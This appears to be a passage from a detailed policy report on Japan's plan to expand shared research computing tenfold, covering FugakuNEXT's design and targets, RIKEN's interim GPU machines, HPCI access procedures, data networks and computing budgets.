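The four university projects together add 932 GPUs. FugakuNEXT should have about 14,000, more than all 17 machines on the ministry's March 2026 list combined. Each of its GPUs should also be several times as fast as today's. MEXT counts FugakuNEXT towards the tenfold target, so whether Japan meets the target depends mostly on this machine.

### The design

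RIKEN launched the project in January 2025 and leads its development. According to RIKEN's *Basic Design Technical Report for the New Flagship System “FugakuNEXT”* (2026), Fujitsu joined in June 2025 and Nvidia in August, and the three worked on the basic design until February 2026. Fujitsu is responsible for the general-purpose processors and for putting the whole system together, and Nvidia for the GPUs.

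Fugaku has 158,976 nodes, each with one processor and no GPU. FugakuNEXT will have at least 3,400 much more powerful nodes. In March, the favoured layout was two Fujitsu processors and four Nvidia GPUs per node, as Kentaro Sano of RIKEN wrote in *富岳NEXT システム検討状況* (2026). That layout would give at least 13,600 GPUs, consistent with MEXT's estimate of about 14,000.

Fujitsu's processor, MONAKA-X, should in principle run programs built for Fugaku without changes. But nearly all of FugakuNEXT's speed is in its GPUs. The processors have a combined double-precision peak of only 48 petaflops, 9% of Fugaku's, so researchers who move a program across unchanged would have far less computing power than they have now.

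RIKEN has therefore started preparing users early. Its seminars, on subjects such as moving programs to GPUs, drew about 1,000 attendances in fiscal 2025, according to *“Made with Japan” による「富岳NEXT」開発の推進*, slides by Satoshi Matsuoka and Masaaki Kondo (2026) for MEXT's HPCI committee. RIKEN also picked 13 scientific programs for early evaluation and began work on six.

At the end of the basic design, a major decision remained about how many GPUs to connect in each group with very fast links. Nvidia offers groups of four and of 72. GPUs in a large group can share memory and work almost like one big processor, which suits training large AI models and running simulations that have to finish sooner, but large groups cost more. Sano's slides allow for a mixture of group sizes.

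### The performance targets

The published targets are minimum values, except for power, which is a maximum.

| | Fugaku | FugakuNEXT target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-precision peak | 0.54 exaflops | 2.6 exaflops | 4.8 |
| 16-bit peak | 2.15 exaflops | 150 exaflops | 70 |
| 8-bit peak, no sparsity | Not given | 300 exaflops | – |
| 8-bit peak, with sparsity | Not given | 600 exaflops | – |
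| Memory bandwidth | 163 petabytes a second | 800 petabytes a second | 4.9 |
| Power | About 30 megawatts | 40 megawatts | 1.3 |

RIKEN (2025) announced the headline figure of 600 exaflops for FugakuNEXT and said it expected the machine to be the world's first "Zetta-scale" system. A zettaflops is 1,000 exaflops, so the target is 60% of a zettaflops with sparsity and 30% without.

MEXT's own goal is at least 50 exaflops of *effective* AI performance, a third of the 16-bit peak. Language model training typically achieves about that fraction of peak, so the two targets are consistent if MEXT had 16-bit training in mind.

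The ministry wants existing simulations to run at 5 to 10 times Fugaku's effective speed. Hardware alone would provide roughly the lower figure, since double-precision speed and memory bandwidth both rise a little less than fivefold. RIKEN aims to run some applications up to 100 times as fast as on Fugaku. Sano attributes a factor of up to 6 to hardware and a factor of up to 20 to software.

Most of the software gain would come from using the AI parts of the chip for simulation. One method is to train a neural network, called a surrogate model, to imitate a slow simulation and then replace part of it. Sano estimated the gain at 10 to 20 times. Another method, the Ozaki scheme, splits each double-precision number into several shorter ones, multiplies them on the fast low-precision units and adds up the results to recover the accuracy. Sano estimated this gain at 2 to 8 times. Both methods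 need a lot of work on each program, and a surrogate is only reliable for cases similar to its training data, so few users should expect a gain near 100 times.

None of these numbers is final. Matsuoka and Kondo wrote that AI and chip technology move quickly and that the project should adapt rather than hold to fixed targets. The 40-megawatt limit on the compute nodes and storage is probably the firmest constraint.

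### RIKEN's interim machines

RIKEN has installed two GPU systems in Kobe that serve partly as preparation for FugakuNEXT. Both use Nvidia's GB200 in groups of four. They are the two RIKEN entries on MEXT's March list, which the ministry drew up before the systems had names.

RIKYU, the larger machine, has 1,600 GPUs and is intended for AI for Science. Keiji Yamamoto of RIKEN (2026), in *スーパーコンピュータ「理究（RIKYU）」／「ROQUO」について*, described three ways to use it. Researchers can submit ordinary batch jobs, call open language models that are kept running for everyone, or run their own models and AI agents continuously. Sharing the models RIKEN runs saves GPUs, because users don't have to load separate copies of the same model.

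In Yamamoto's slides, RIKYU's AI speed is about 7.2 times Fugaku's. That figure compares RIKYU's 8-bit speed, apparently with sparsity, with Fugaku's 16-bit speed. RIKYU is a little under twice as fast as Fugaku at 16 bits without sparsity, and about an eighth as fast at double precision.

ROQUO has 540 GPUs and works with two quantum computers, one from IBM and one from Quantinuum. It reached 19.8 petaflops on the Linpack benchmark, according to RIKEN's *New Supercomputer "ROQUO" for the Quantum-HPC Hybrid Platform Enters Operation* (2026). Its funding came through NEDO, an agency under the industry ministry.

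ROQUO has been running since June 2026, but RIKYU's start date is less clear. In November 2025 Nvidia expected both systems to be operational in spring 2026. RIKEN (2026) later scheduled RIKYU's full operation for July, but on 9 October INTERNET Watch's *新スパコン「理究」が本格稼働へ。「ROQUO」で量子HPC連携も加速* (2026) still described it as moving towards full operation. It had users by November, up to 375 by RIKEN's count.

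The 2,140 GPUs in RIKYU and ROQUO cannot yet all be counted as shared capacity. RIKEN has not said what percentage of either machine outside users will be able to use. It built RIKYU first for AGIS, its own programme to develop foundation models for science. Winners of two MEXT grant schemes, ARiSE for large projects and SPReAD for small exploratory ones, can also use RIKYU, and RIKEN plans to support wider use in Japan and abroad. ROQUO is for members of the quantum project, and a test programme is planned for other users.

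### Adding up the machines

The sum below starts from the March list. It does not add RIKYU and ROQUO, because the 13,364 GPUs already include theirs. Speeds are 16-bit peaks without sparsity. The university figures use the chip manufacturers' specifications, assuming Hokkaido's unnamed GPUs are Nvidia Blackwells, and the FugakuNEXT figure is RIKEN's target of 150 exaflops.

| | GPUs | Compared with March 2026 | 16-bit peak | Compared with March 2026 |
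|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 list | 13,364 | 1.0 | 15.2 exaflops | 1.0 |
| With the four university projects | 14,296 | 1.1 | 18.5 exaflops | 1.2 |
| With FugakuNEXT as well | About 28,300 | 2.1 | 168.5 exaflops | 11.1 |
| After retiring all V100s and A100s | About 26,300 | 2.0 | 168.1 exaflops | 11.1 |
| After also retiring all H100s, H200s and GH200s | About 17,700 | 1.3 | 159.6 exaflops | 10.5 |

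The announced machines roughly double the total number of GPUs. Even if each of the four universities had installed the 500 GPUs that MEXT first had in mind for a large site, the total would be about 29,400, or 2.2 times the baseline. But the machines take Japan past the tenfold target if computing is measured by speed. The increase is similar at 8 bits without sparsity, to about 11.5 times the baseline.

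FugakuNEXT accounts for nearly all of the increase from the announced machines. It is designed to be about ten times as fast as everything on the ministry's list combined. This could be where the policy's "tenfold" comes from, though MEXT has not linked the two figures.

The FugakuNEXT project also predates the target. A MEXT expert committee set the machine's main performance goals in June 2024, and RIKEN began the project 14 months before the ministry adopted the policy. If the ministry measures peak AI speed and counts all of FugakuNEXT, it could meet the target with machines it had already decided to build, plus a few modest ones. Without FugakuNEXT, the announced machines would increase capacity by only about 20%, and reaching the target would take 46 more systems the size of Tokyo's.

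The older machines hardly affect the speed total. MEXT's list gives no retirement dates, so the last two rows are assumptions. The V100s and A100s will almost certainly be gone by 2031. ABCI 3.0 and most of the other machines with H100s or related chips are harder to predict. They opened in 2024 or early 2025 and will be about six years old at the deadline, which is the useful life Hanawa estimated. Their owners will probably replace many of them, which would raise the total, but have not announced how.

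The target would be much easier to meet if the baseline left out RIKYU and ROQUO, because the same machines would amount to a 17-fold increase in 2031.

### Where the total could fall short

The 16-bit total, which includes all of FugakuNEXT, is only about a tenth above the target. To reach ten times the March figure, MEXT would have to count at least 89% of the machine, or 95% if the H100 generation retires without replacement. But the target is for AI for Science, and FugakuNEXT also has to take over the weather, earthquake and engineering simulations that now run on Fugaku. If half its time went to conventional simulation and MEXT left that half out, the increase would be about 6 times. Researchers also run simulations on today's GPUs, so leaving out simulation would lower the baseline too. Simulation will probably take up a larger share of FugakuNEXT's time, though, because the machine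 it replaces was built for that purpose.

The chip's performance is also uncertain. To meet the targets with 14,000 GPUs, each one needs about 21 petaflops at 8 bits and 11 at 16 bits. Nvidia's Vera Rubin, the 2026 chip Tokyo has chosen, delivers about 17.5 at 8 bits and 4 at 16 bits, so it would need a modest improvement to meet the first target and an almost threefold one to meet the second. Nvidia has recently put most of its effort into speeding up calculations with shorter numbers. If FugakuNEXT's chips kept Rubin's ratio of 8-bit to 16-bit speed, the machine could reach 300 exaflops at 8 bits but only about 70 at 16 bits. The total increase at 16 bits would then be less than sixfold, though the ministry could still report the tenfold target as met if it measured progress at 8 bits.

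The number of GPUs open to outsiders would grow even less, from about 4,000 to 18,750, or 4.7 times. This estimate assumes that owners open 30% of the GPUs on the March list, the share of their computing that the main university centres gave HPCI in fiscal 2024. It also assumes that the four universities share what they have promised and that RIKEN opens all of FugakuNEXT. Researchers would get much faster GPUs, but the number of projects that could each have one to themselves would grow less than fivefold, compared with the planned tenfold increase in computing.

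Depending on one machine for 89% of the total speed also has a practical risk, because a shutdown of FugakuNEXT in 2031 would stop most of the country's shared AI computing at once. RIKEN halted Fugaku in November 2026 after an intruder broke into the systems that run it, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in *スパコン「富岳」に不正アクセス、運用を停止 利用者4597人の情報や外部接続の鍵が流出の恐れ* (2026). RIKEN later found signs that someone had taken 430 private keys that users had stored on Fugaku for logging in to other systems, according to GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、他機関につながる秘密鍵430件に持ち出しの痕跡* (2026).

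### A start "around 2030"

If FugakuNEXT started in the summer of 2031, it would miss the tenfold target's deadline of 31 March 2031, even though most people would consider that start "around 2030". Total capacity at the deadline would be about 1.2 times the March 2026 level, plus the capacity of any other machines institutions had bought by then.

FugakuNEXT's start depends on two unfinished chips and a new building. Fujitsu plans to have MONAKA-X made in 2029 on a 1.4-nanometre process, which is more advanced than any in mass production in 2026. Nvidia has to finish a GPU whose memory design was still undecided after the basic design. RIKEN began procuring the building on 27 February 2026 as a single contract for design, construction and maintenance, which it judged best for schedule and cost. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on large systems, lists installation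 in 2029 and operation in 2030, which leaves at most about a year for delays.

RIKEN took 11 months to move Fugaku from trial use in April 2020 to full service in March 2021. If FugakuNEXT needs as long, its trial period must begin by about the end of April 2030 for full service to start before the deadline. MEXT could also count a machine in trial use, which would give RIKEN most of another year. The policy doesn't rule this out, but researchers would have only limited access during that time. Even RIKYU, a far smaller system with chips already on the market, seems to have started full service months later than first planned.

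Before FugakuNEXT, RIKEN's roadmap includes one more machine, a test system with a similar configuration. RIKEN has not given its size, but it would have to be very large to make up for a missed deadline.

### Avoiding another gap

The last change of flagship supercomputer left Japanese researchers short of computing power. RIKEN ran Fugaku's predecessor, the K computer, from September 2012 to August 2019, then removed it and installed Fugaku in the same place. Fugaku entered full service about a year and a half later. In the meantime, universities and other institutes used their own supercomputers to meet demand, according to JST's *RIKEN developing successor to Fugaku supercomputer* (2025).

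For a study of how to run the next generation of machines, researchers asked nine university computing centres what they planned to buy up to fiscal 2030. University of Tokyo's *「運用技術調査研究」令和6年度成果報告要約版* (2025) concluded that the centres could not bridge a gap by themselves, and that their plans from fiscal 2028 onwards were only hopes. In fiscal 2024 the nine centres together had about a third of Fugaku's double-precision peak, and the part they gave to HPCI was only a tenth of it. RIKYU and ROQUO together would add 85 petaflops at double precision, or 16% of Fugaku.

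This time RIKEN plans to put FugakuNEXT in a separate building next to Fugaku, so that engineers can install and test it while Fugaku is still running. On its project page, *FugakuNEXT*, RIKEN promises to minimise any period without computing during the move. It is also considering installing the new storage in stages, so that users can move their data before Fugaku closes. Copying years of research data takes a long time, and projects can make little use of the new machine until their data are on it.

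Running Fugaku and FugakuNEXT at the same time would also be difficult. Fugaku draws about 30 megawatts and FugakuNEXT may draw up to 40, so running both at full load could take up to about 70 megawatts before cooling. Fugaku will also be nine years old in March 2030, two years older than K was when it closed. If FugakuNEXT is late, RIKEN will have to keep Fugaku running for longer or accept a gap between the two machines, which MEXT promises to avoid only "as far as possible".

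A gap between Fugaku and FugakuNEXT would barely affect progress towards the tenfold target, because Fugaku is not on the ministry's list. It would mainly hurt researchers who run large simulations.

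## How researchers get computing time

A researcher who wanted free computing time on one of Japan's shared supercomputers from April 2026 had to apply around September 2025. Action item 13 commits MEXT to shortening that wait as well as adding hardware. The ministry wants researchers to be able to submit a job without choosing a machine by the end of the decade, and have it run on whichever one has capacity.

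### Applying to HPCI today

MEXT pays a foundation, the Research Organization for Information Science and Technology (RIST), to run HPCI's central office. RIST collects applications for Fugaku and the other shared machines through one website and organises their review. The machines' owners still run them under their own rules, as MEXT noted in a draft evaluation of HPCI in August 2026.

Researchers at universities, public institutes and companies can apply. One category is for people aged 39 or under, and RIST extends the age limit for those who lost research time to childbirth, childcare or caring for relatives. Companies new to supercomputing can ask for a small trial project at any time, and companies that want to keep their results secret can pay for computing time.

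Most academic projects go through the main yearly call. Osaka University's *Call for proposals for research projects using the HPCI System of FY2026* (2025) advertised it in early September, for projects running from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2027. A second yearly call covers only Fugaku. Researchers compete for only part of Fugaku's time, because MEXT reserves some of it for government priorities and for RIKEN's own work.

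An application goes through these steps:

1. The project leader registers for an HPCI-ID, describes the research and names a first-choice and second-choice machine, with the amount of time needed.
2. Reviewers score the proposal. On machines other than Fugaku, AI and data science have had priority since fiscal 2024. If both choices are full, RIST can offer a highly rated project a different machine of the same type.
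3. The members prove their identity, either at a nearby centre or remotely. The leader checks where they live and work, for export-control purposes.
4. The centre opens a local account for each member. HPCI's single sign-on lets them use one identity on several machines, but each centre still manages its own accounts.
5. The members copy their data to the machine, install their software and join that machine's queue.

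Accepted academic projects generally pay nothing. RIST pays the centres' usage charges with money from MEXT, and in return the researchers publish a report on their results. They can delay publication by two years if they are applying for a patent.

Applying therefore takes more time than money. Researchers wait about half a year between applying and starting, and someone who has an idea just after the deadline may wait 18 months. Faster routes exist, but researchers have to look for them centre by centre. JHPCN, a joint research programme of eight university centres, opened its call for fiscal 2025 in mid-November 2024 and announced the results on 6 January. At Osaka University, researchers can pay for general use or apply for a reviewed scheme in which the centre covers the charge. In March, *【阪大】2026年度 公募型利用制度(追加募集)のご案内* (Hayami, 2026) announced an extra round of the reviewed scheme, with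 a deadline of 10 April.

### How tight the supply is

HPCI had about 32,600 cumulative users by the end of January 2026, up from 13,600 in March 2020. The number of applications has grown too, according to a self-assessment of HPCI that MEXT gave its advisers in March 2026. The table shows how many projects applied and how many won time on the kind of machine they requested.

| Fiscal year | Fugaku, main call | Other machines, main call | Fugaku, second call |
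|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 49 of 83 (59%) | 60 of 66 (91%) | 28 of 51 (55%) |
| 2023 | 68 of 99 (69%) | 58 of 79 (73%) | 34 of 63 (54%) |
| 2024 | 83 of 99 (84%) | 66 of 94 (70%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| 2025 | 84 of 105 (80%) | 75 of 100 (75%) | 39 of 58 (67%) |

Applications for machines other than Fugaku, which include nearly all the GPUs, rose by half in three years, and the acceptance rate fell from 91% to 75%. Fugaku's acceptance rate rose, but from fiscal 2024 RIST capped the time each project could request in order to keep that rate from falling, so the increase does not mean that competition for time eased.

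An acceptance rate of three in four would be high for research grants, so rejections alone hardly amount to a crisis. But these figures count projects, and one large project can use as much time as dozens of small ones. They also leave out researchers who asked for less than they needed because of the cap, or who never applied because the wait was too long. For computing power, MEXT reported only that supply, requests and allocations had all grown. There is clearer evidence of a shortage at the Institute of Science Tokyo, where the TSUBAME4.0 supercomputer reached its limit for outside users in early August two years in a row. After that, the institute accepted only very small new academic projects and some industrial ones.

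In the call for its GPU grants, MEXT (2026) wrote that HPCI's present supply could hardly meet the surge in demand from AI for Science. But MEXT's August evaluation, held to decide whether HPCI deserved continued funding, found that supply had expanded appropriately with users' needs. Both could be true, because the evaluation covered several past years of mostly conventional computing, while the call concerned future demand. The difference suggests that "congestion" partly means demand MEXT expects, rather than a queue it has measured.

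### The next-generation HPCI

Under MEXT's plan, researchers should be able to reach every shared machine from one place, use several machines as if they were one pool, and start computing when they need to. The ministry divides the work on the system into three phases.

| Phase | Who can pay for time from a research grant | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | Winners of named AI for Science programmes | Shorter waits, a rebuilt application website |
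| 2027–28 | Winners of more programmes | Wider use of common vouchers |
| 2029–30 | Any researcher | Jobs go automatically to a machine that can run them |

Paid use comes first because it needs new rules more than new technology. Applicants can apply at any time instead of waiting for the yearly call. The first version covers winners of SPReAD and ARiSE grants, as well as a programme for writing scientific software and two research areas funded by JST. MEXT marked this track "under consideration" on 16 June 2026 but described it as established in its 30 June version.

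The change matters most for short grants. A SPReAD project lasts only about half a year, so its money would run out before a project accepted through the main call could start. Payments also give the centres a more predictable income for running their new machines. But paying for access favours researchers who already have grants, and the June slides do not specify how much of each machine will stay free of charge. If demand from paying users grows faster than capacity, researchers without grants could wait longer than they do now.

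Common vouchers would replace separate payments to each centre. At present, researchers who pay for computing time often have to decide at the start of the year how much to spend on each machine, then pay for six or twelve months in advance. Kenjiro Taura of the University of Tokyo, who chairs the ministry's working group on the next-generation HPCI, has proposed a shared wallet. Researchers would spend the same credit on any machine, and each machine's owner would receive money according to use. In July MEXT proposed common points that researchers could also spend on storage, laboratory equipment and AI tools.

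Another obstacle is installing software on each new machine. Containers reduce this work by packaging a program with the libraries and settings it needs. A researcher can prepare a container on a small machine and then run it on a large one with few or no changes.

The most ambitious part is the resource broker, or meta-scheduler, a program that coordinates the schedulers of all the machines. A researcher would specify the number and type of GPUs, the memory, the expected running time, the container and the location of the data. The broker would compare these requirements with each machine's queue and prices, choose a machine, arrange for the data to be there and pass the job to the local scheduler.

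Queueing theory can show how much pooling could help. Suppose ten centres can each run one large job at a time, jobs arrive at random and last a day on average, and every centre is busy 80% of the time. With ten separate queues, a job waits four days on average. With one queue for all ten centres, it waits about five hours. The real improvement would be smaller, since many jobs can run only on certain machines and researchers tend to submit jobs at the same times, such as before conference deadlines. Pooling also adds no capacity, so if researchers want more time than all the centres have, many will still go without.

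### One training job in both systems

Suppose a materials scientist has 20 terabytes of microscope images and wants to train a model with 1 billion parameters on them. Training processes about a trillion small image patches, including repeats. On 16 H100 GPUs running at 40% of their peak speed, this takes 11 days, or about 4,200 GPU-hours.

| | HPCI's main call today | Next-generation HPCI, as planned for 2029–30 |
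|---|---|---|
| Scientist has the idea | May | May |
| Application | September, for a named machine | May, for a number of GPU-hours |
| Computing starts | The following April | Probably within days |
| Choice of machine | The scientist, seven months ahead | The broker, when the job is ready |
| Software | Installed and tested on the chosen machine | A container that works on several machines |
| Payment | RIST pays the centre | A voucher bought with grant money |
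| If the machine fails | Wait for repairs | Continue on another machine |

Today the scientist waits almost 11 months for 11 days of computing. Kyushu University's Genkai stops jobs of this size after 48 hours, so training there also has to be split into six jobs. Before each job ends, the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which the next job can continue.

A scientist with money can already avoid most of the wait by paying a university centre directly. At Hokkaido's 2025 fee of 56 yen per GPU-hour, the job would cost around 240,000 yen, compared with 1.3 to 2.5 million yen from a commercial provider. Much of the first phase's benefit could therefore come from making this option easier to find and use. The broker would help more when a scientist's preferred centre is full.

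In the planned system, the job might go to Tokyo's new machine, where 16 Vera Rubin GPUs could finish it in about three days at the same efficiency. The broker could also move the job halfway through, because a checkpoint for a model of this size is only about 16 gigabytes and takes seconds to send. The 20 terabytes of images are harder to move, so it would make sense to keep the job near its data or copy the images to a second site in advance.

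### Why pooling is hard

The machines in the pool will have different chips. A container built for Nvidia GPUs will not run on the AMD chips in Tsukuba's Sirius, because the two companies use different low-level software. Nvidia machines also have processors with different instruction sets, Arm in those built on the GH200 and GB200 and x86 in others such as Genkai and TSUBAME4.0. A container therefore needs a version for each combination of GPU and processor, and someone has to test them all. The speed of large training jobs also depends on the network inside a machine, so a program that runs well on one system may run slowly on another.

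Pricing is also difficult. An hour on a new GPU can be worth several on an old one, so a voucher needs an exchange rate between machines. If every GPU-hour cost the same, researchers would all ask for the newest chips and leave the others idle. But if the rate were based on peak speed at low precision, anyone running conventional simulations on the newest GPUs would pay for speed they could not use.

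Each centre also has its own security rules, and a mistake can do more damage when the machines are connected. Whoever broke into Fugaku appears to have taken users' keys to other systems. HPCI has replaced its old login certificates with access tokens, which can expire after a short time, but users who leave permanent keys on a machine weaken that protection.

The centres also have yet to settle who is legally responsible if an AI agent at one centre starts jobs at another and something goes wrong. In slides that MEXT included in its June paper, Kazuki Yoshizoe of Kyushu University wrote that agents could technically do this, but the centres would have to agree on responsibility before allowing it. He proposed starting with tests between a few systems. His plan has no high-security storage for genetic data, so medical researchers may not be able to use every machine in the pool.

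In December 2025 MEXT said that HPCI had so many committees that decisions were slow, and that responsibility was unclear because neither RIST nor the machine operators had authority over the other. The ministry also doubted that one organisation could still do everything HPCI needed. It plans to choose HPCI's next operator during fiscal 2026, under new requirements.

MEXT has some influence over the owners. Its call for GPU grant applications required the winning universities to agree to help make their machines work together. The ministry also plans to write common requirements and give the name "next-generation HPCI" to institutions that can meet them. But the industry ministry's institute, AIST, already sells time on ABCI 3.0 through its own prepaid points, so a common voucher would need both ministries to agree on how to exchange it for those points.

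Engineers have studied the technical side of linking research computers for some time. In *複数計算資源の連携・次世代HPCIのセキュリティ*, Atsuko Takefusa (2025) of the National Institute of Informatics (NII) described a project on moving jobs and data between the flagship and other supercomputers, and on sending overflow to commercial clouds. A MEXT (2025) report on operating the next machines covered workflows that span several sites and jobs started directly from JupyterLab, a notebook program many scientists use. This work makes it plausible that a limited broker could link a few similar GPU systems by 2030. A broker that covers all 14 institutions and every kind of job seems much less likely by then.

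### Moving and storing the data

A broker can send a job to another city only if the data can get there reasonably quickly. The backbone of SINET, which NII runs, carries 400 gigabits (billion bits) per second. MEXT wants to double this by fiscal 2028 with 800-gigabit technology, and to install 400-gigabit international lines.

A petabyte is 8 million billion bits, so sending one at 400 gigabits per second takes 20,000 seconds, or just over five and a half hours. At 800 gigabits per second, it takes 10,000 seconds. These times assume that the whole line is free and that storage at both ends is fast enough to keep up.

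| Speed | 20 terabytes of images | 1 petabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 4.4 hours | 9.3 days |
| 100 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 22 hours |
| 400 gigabits per second | 7 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| 800 gigabits per second | 3 minutes | 2.8 hours |

Many universities connect to SINET at 10 or 100 gigabits per second, so their researchers would gain little from a faster backbone unless their own line was also upgraded. A faster backbone would most help large centres that send each other a lot of data at once. The University of Tokyo and RIKEN have already prepared an 800-gigabit test between their sites in Kashiwa and Kobe, using storage equipment they no longer need for users.

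Those two sites also hold HPCI's shared storage, with 97 petabytes in Kashiwa and 95 in Kobe. Both store copies of the same data, which lets users keep working when one site closes for maintenance but limits the usable total to about 95 petabytes. Every accepted project has received 500 gigabytes automatically since October 2024, but the materials scientist would need 40 times as much.

The planned fivefold increase in storage applies to a different system, NII RDC, where researchers manage and publish their data. MEXT wants NII to add AI tools that label data automatically, so that other researchers can train models on them. But if the stored data grow fivefold while the network only doubles in speed, copying all of them will take two and a half times as long as it does now. The broker will therefore have to run many jobs near the data they use, instead of moving the data to wherever a GPU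 is free.

### Commercial and foreign computing

In April 2026 MEXT named three ways to reach the tenfold target: building machines in Japan, using private Japanese computing and cooperating with other countries. The June and July slides listed the last two only as options the ministry was considering.

Researchers can already use grants to buy commercial computing. SPReAD grants of up to 5 million yen, for example, can pay for GPU time from universities or companies. If all 1,000 winners in the programme's first year spent the maximum on commercial H100s at 300 to 600 yen an hour, they would get 8 to 17 million GPU-hours. That equals 950 to 1,900 GPUs running all year, or 7% to 14% of the number on the ministry's March list. Most winners will also have other costs, so these grants help individual researchers but add little towards the target.

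MEXT could also buy commercial time centrally and offer it through HPCI. The broker could then send jobs to a company's data centre when the university machines were full. MEXT's working group includes an employee of Sakura Internet, a Japanese company that rents out GPUs, and one from OpenAI's Japanese subsidiary. Their knowledge is relevant, but companies like theirs could gain if the ministry bought more commercial services. The industry ministry also matters because it has subsidised GPU clouds run by Sakura and other Japanese companies.

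Sending research data to a company raises legal questions. In the March policy's checklist for sensitive data, MEXT tells researchers to consider whether foreign law could force a provider to disclose what they upload and, if necessary, to check where the provider handles it. Unless a broker applied such conditions automatically, researchers would have to check each provider themselves.

The main foreign route to computing time is through cooperation with the United States. On 26 January 2026 MEXT and the US Department of Energy signed a statement of intent to cooperate on AI for science, supercomputing and quantum technology. The next day the department's Argonne National Laboratory signed a memorandum with RIKEN, Fujitsu and Nvidia on developing computer designs. On 4 June the two governments agreed a partnership on the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for AI in science. Working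 groups in 11 fields are discussing joint research, which MEXT says could include sharing computing and data.

As MEXT describes them, none of these agreements guarantees Japanese researchers a set number of GPU-hours. They could give researchers access to machines larger than any in Japan, but probably for joint projects rather than for anyone who applies through HPCI. If American scientists receive time on FugakuNEXT in return, that time should be subtracted from Japan's total.

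### Should rented or borrowed time count?

The case for counting rented time toward the target is based on researchers' needs. The materials scientist who needs 4,200 GPU-hours has no reason to care who owns the GPUs. Renting is quicker than building, works well for short peaks in demand and leaves the risk of outdated chips with the provider. If the broker works as planned, users may not know whether a job ran at a university or a company. A target that ignored rented time could push MEXT to buy machines even where renting would give researchers more computing time for the same money.

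Rented capacity lasts only as long as someone pays for it. MEXT could rent GPUs for March 2031, report that it had met the target, and let the contract end in April. Universities that won large GPU grants, by contrast, must share their machines for at least five years. Time borrowed from a foreign laboratory is even less secure, because the laboratory can change its priorities. Relying on it would also weaken MEXT's argument for autonomy.

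Under the current rules, shared resources seem to be ones that an institution owns. When universities asked what joining HPCI meant, MEXT (2026) answered that an institution provides computers or storage that it holds, within the shared framework. On that definition, time a researcher rents from Amazon is not a shared resource. Capacity that a university leased long-term and opened to researchers nationwide would be closer to one, but would still fit the wording only loosely.

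Whether rented computing time should count toward the tenfold target depends largely on the unit of measurement. In a total of peak speed, GPUs rented for one month would count as much as the same GPUs in a machine that runs for six years. If the ministry instead counted GPU-hours delivered over a year, the one-month rental would count for a twelfth as much as a full year's use. Rented or borrowed time could reasonably count on that basis if researchers across the country could apply for it and if MEXT also included such time in the 2026 baseline. The ministry would have to avoid counting the same hours twice, once when a university offers them and again when a researcher pays for them with a voucher. It should also publish a separate total for machines in Japan, since a contract abroad does little for the country's autonomy.

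## Money, electricity and staff

By autumn 2026 Japan's parliament had approved about 54 billion yen for FugakuNEXT and new shared GPUs. In August MEXT requested another 77 billion yen for the same two purposes in fiscal 2027. Together, these sums would not cover electricity, repairs or the staff needed to keep the machines useful.

### Money voted, requested and proposed

Most of the money approved so far came from the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget, which parliament passed separately from the regular annual budget. The table lists only the computing items in that budget, the regular fiscal 2026 budget and MEXT's August request.

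| Billion yen | FY2025 supplementary (voted) | FY2026 regular (voted) | FY2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FugakuNEXT | 37.3 | 1.0 | 27.9 |
| New shared computing for AI for Science | 7.6 | – | 49.5 |
| Running Fugaku | 1.1 | 14.6 | 18.1 |
| Running HPCI | – | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Total | 46.0 | 17.7 | 98.2 |

Parliament voted tens of billions of yen for new machines, but the regular budget for running Fugaku and HPCI fell from 17.3 billion yen in fiscal 2025 to 16.7 billion in fiscal 2026, and all of the cut was to Fugaku's funding.

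FugakuNEXT has depended almost entirely on supplementary budgets. It received 6.9 billion yen from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget, according to the slides MEXT presented in Osaka, and 37.3 billion a year later. The regular budgets for fiscal 2025 and 2026 added only 1.8 billion. Supplementary budgets can provide money quickly, but a project cannot count on them every year.

The August request would move much of this spending into the regular budget. The 98.2 billion yen requested is 54% more than the fiscal 2026 budget and the supplementary budget just before it combined. This is a fairer comparison than with the fiscal 2026 budget alone, which gives a more than fivefold increase. The largest change is in new shared computing, where the request is six and a half times the 7.6 billion yen for the four university projects. In an interim strategy of 10 July, which MEXT quoted in the request,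 the government named this gradual expansion and FugakuNEXT as the two routes to the tenfold target.

About three-quarters of the computing request, including nearly all the equipment money but not the running costs, appears to fall in a special category for investment in a "strong and prosperous Japan". MEXT used the same category for 298.4 of the 378.9 billion yen it requested for AI for Science as a whole, so the outcome depends heavily on how much of the category survives negotiations with the finance ministry. MEXT's total request was a record 8.775 trillion yen, up 49.2% (Jiji Press, *Japan Education Min. Eyes Record 8.7 T. Yen in FY '27 Budget*), which leaves a lot of room for cuts.

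Some funding for computing comes under other budget headings. For example, the budget for RIKEN's AGIS programme would grow from 2.6 to 20.3 billion yen, partly to add computing for AI agents, but MEXT did not give a separate figure for computing.

Parliament passed an extra budget of 3.11 trillion yen on 5 June 2026 to soften the effect of high energy prices. *Japan parliament enacts 3.11 trln yen extra budget for FY 2026* (Xinhua, 2026) lists the main items as a reserve fund, energy subsidies and grants to municipalities, with nothing for research computing. In October the government was considering a second extra budget for disaster relief, as Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japan plant neuen Nachtragshaushalt für Katastrophenhilfe*.

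In an AI white paper, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed a longer commitment of 1 trillion yen over five years to develop AI agents and AI-driven research systems, according to JST's *Building an AI research pipeline* (2026). The proposal is not a budget, and it covers more than computing. It averages 200 billion yen a year, about half of what MEXT later requested for AI for Science in fiscal 2027. If computing received about a quarter of the money, as in MEXT's request, it would get some 260 billion yen over five years.

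In July the cabinet approved a strategy for 370 trillion yen of investment in AI, semiconductors and other industries through fiscal 2040, as Li (2026) reported in *Japan loosens fiscal reins for JPY370 trillion AI, semiconductor strategy*. That total includes private investment, and it shows that the government is willing to spend, but not how much will go to research computers.

### What a tenfold increase would cost

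MEXT has not said what the target will cost, but its university grants give a rough guide. Their original ceiling was 5 billion yen for about 500 GPUs, or about 10 million yen per installed GPU.

The results so far are both above and below that figure. Tokyo's grant comes to about 5 million yen for each of its 720 GPUs, excluding storage and cooling. If MEXT spends the whole 7.6 billion yen, about 4 billion will go to the other three projects and the new application website, or nearly 19 million yen for each of the remaining 212 GPUs. Small systems therefore seem to cost much more per GPU, although part of this money buys other things. The average for the whole programme is about 8 million yen per GPU.

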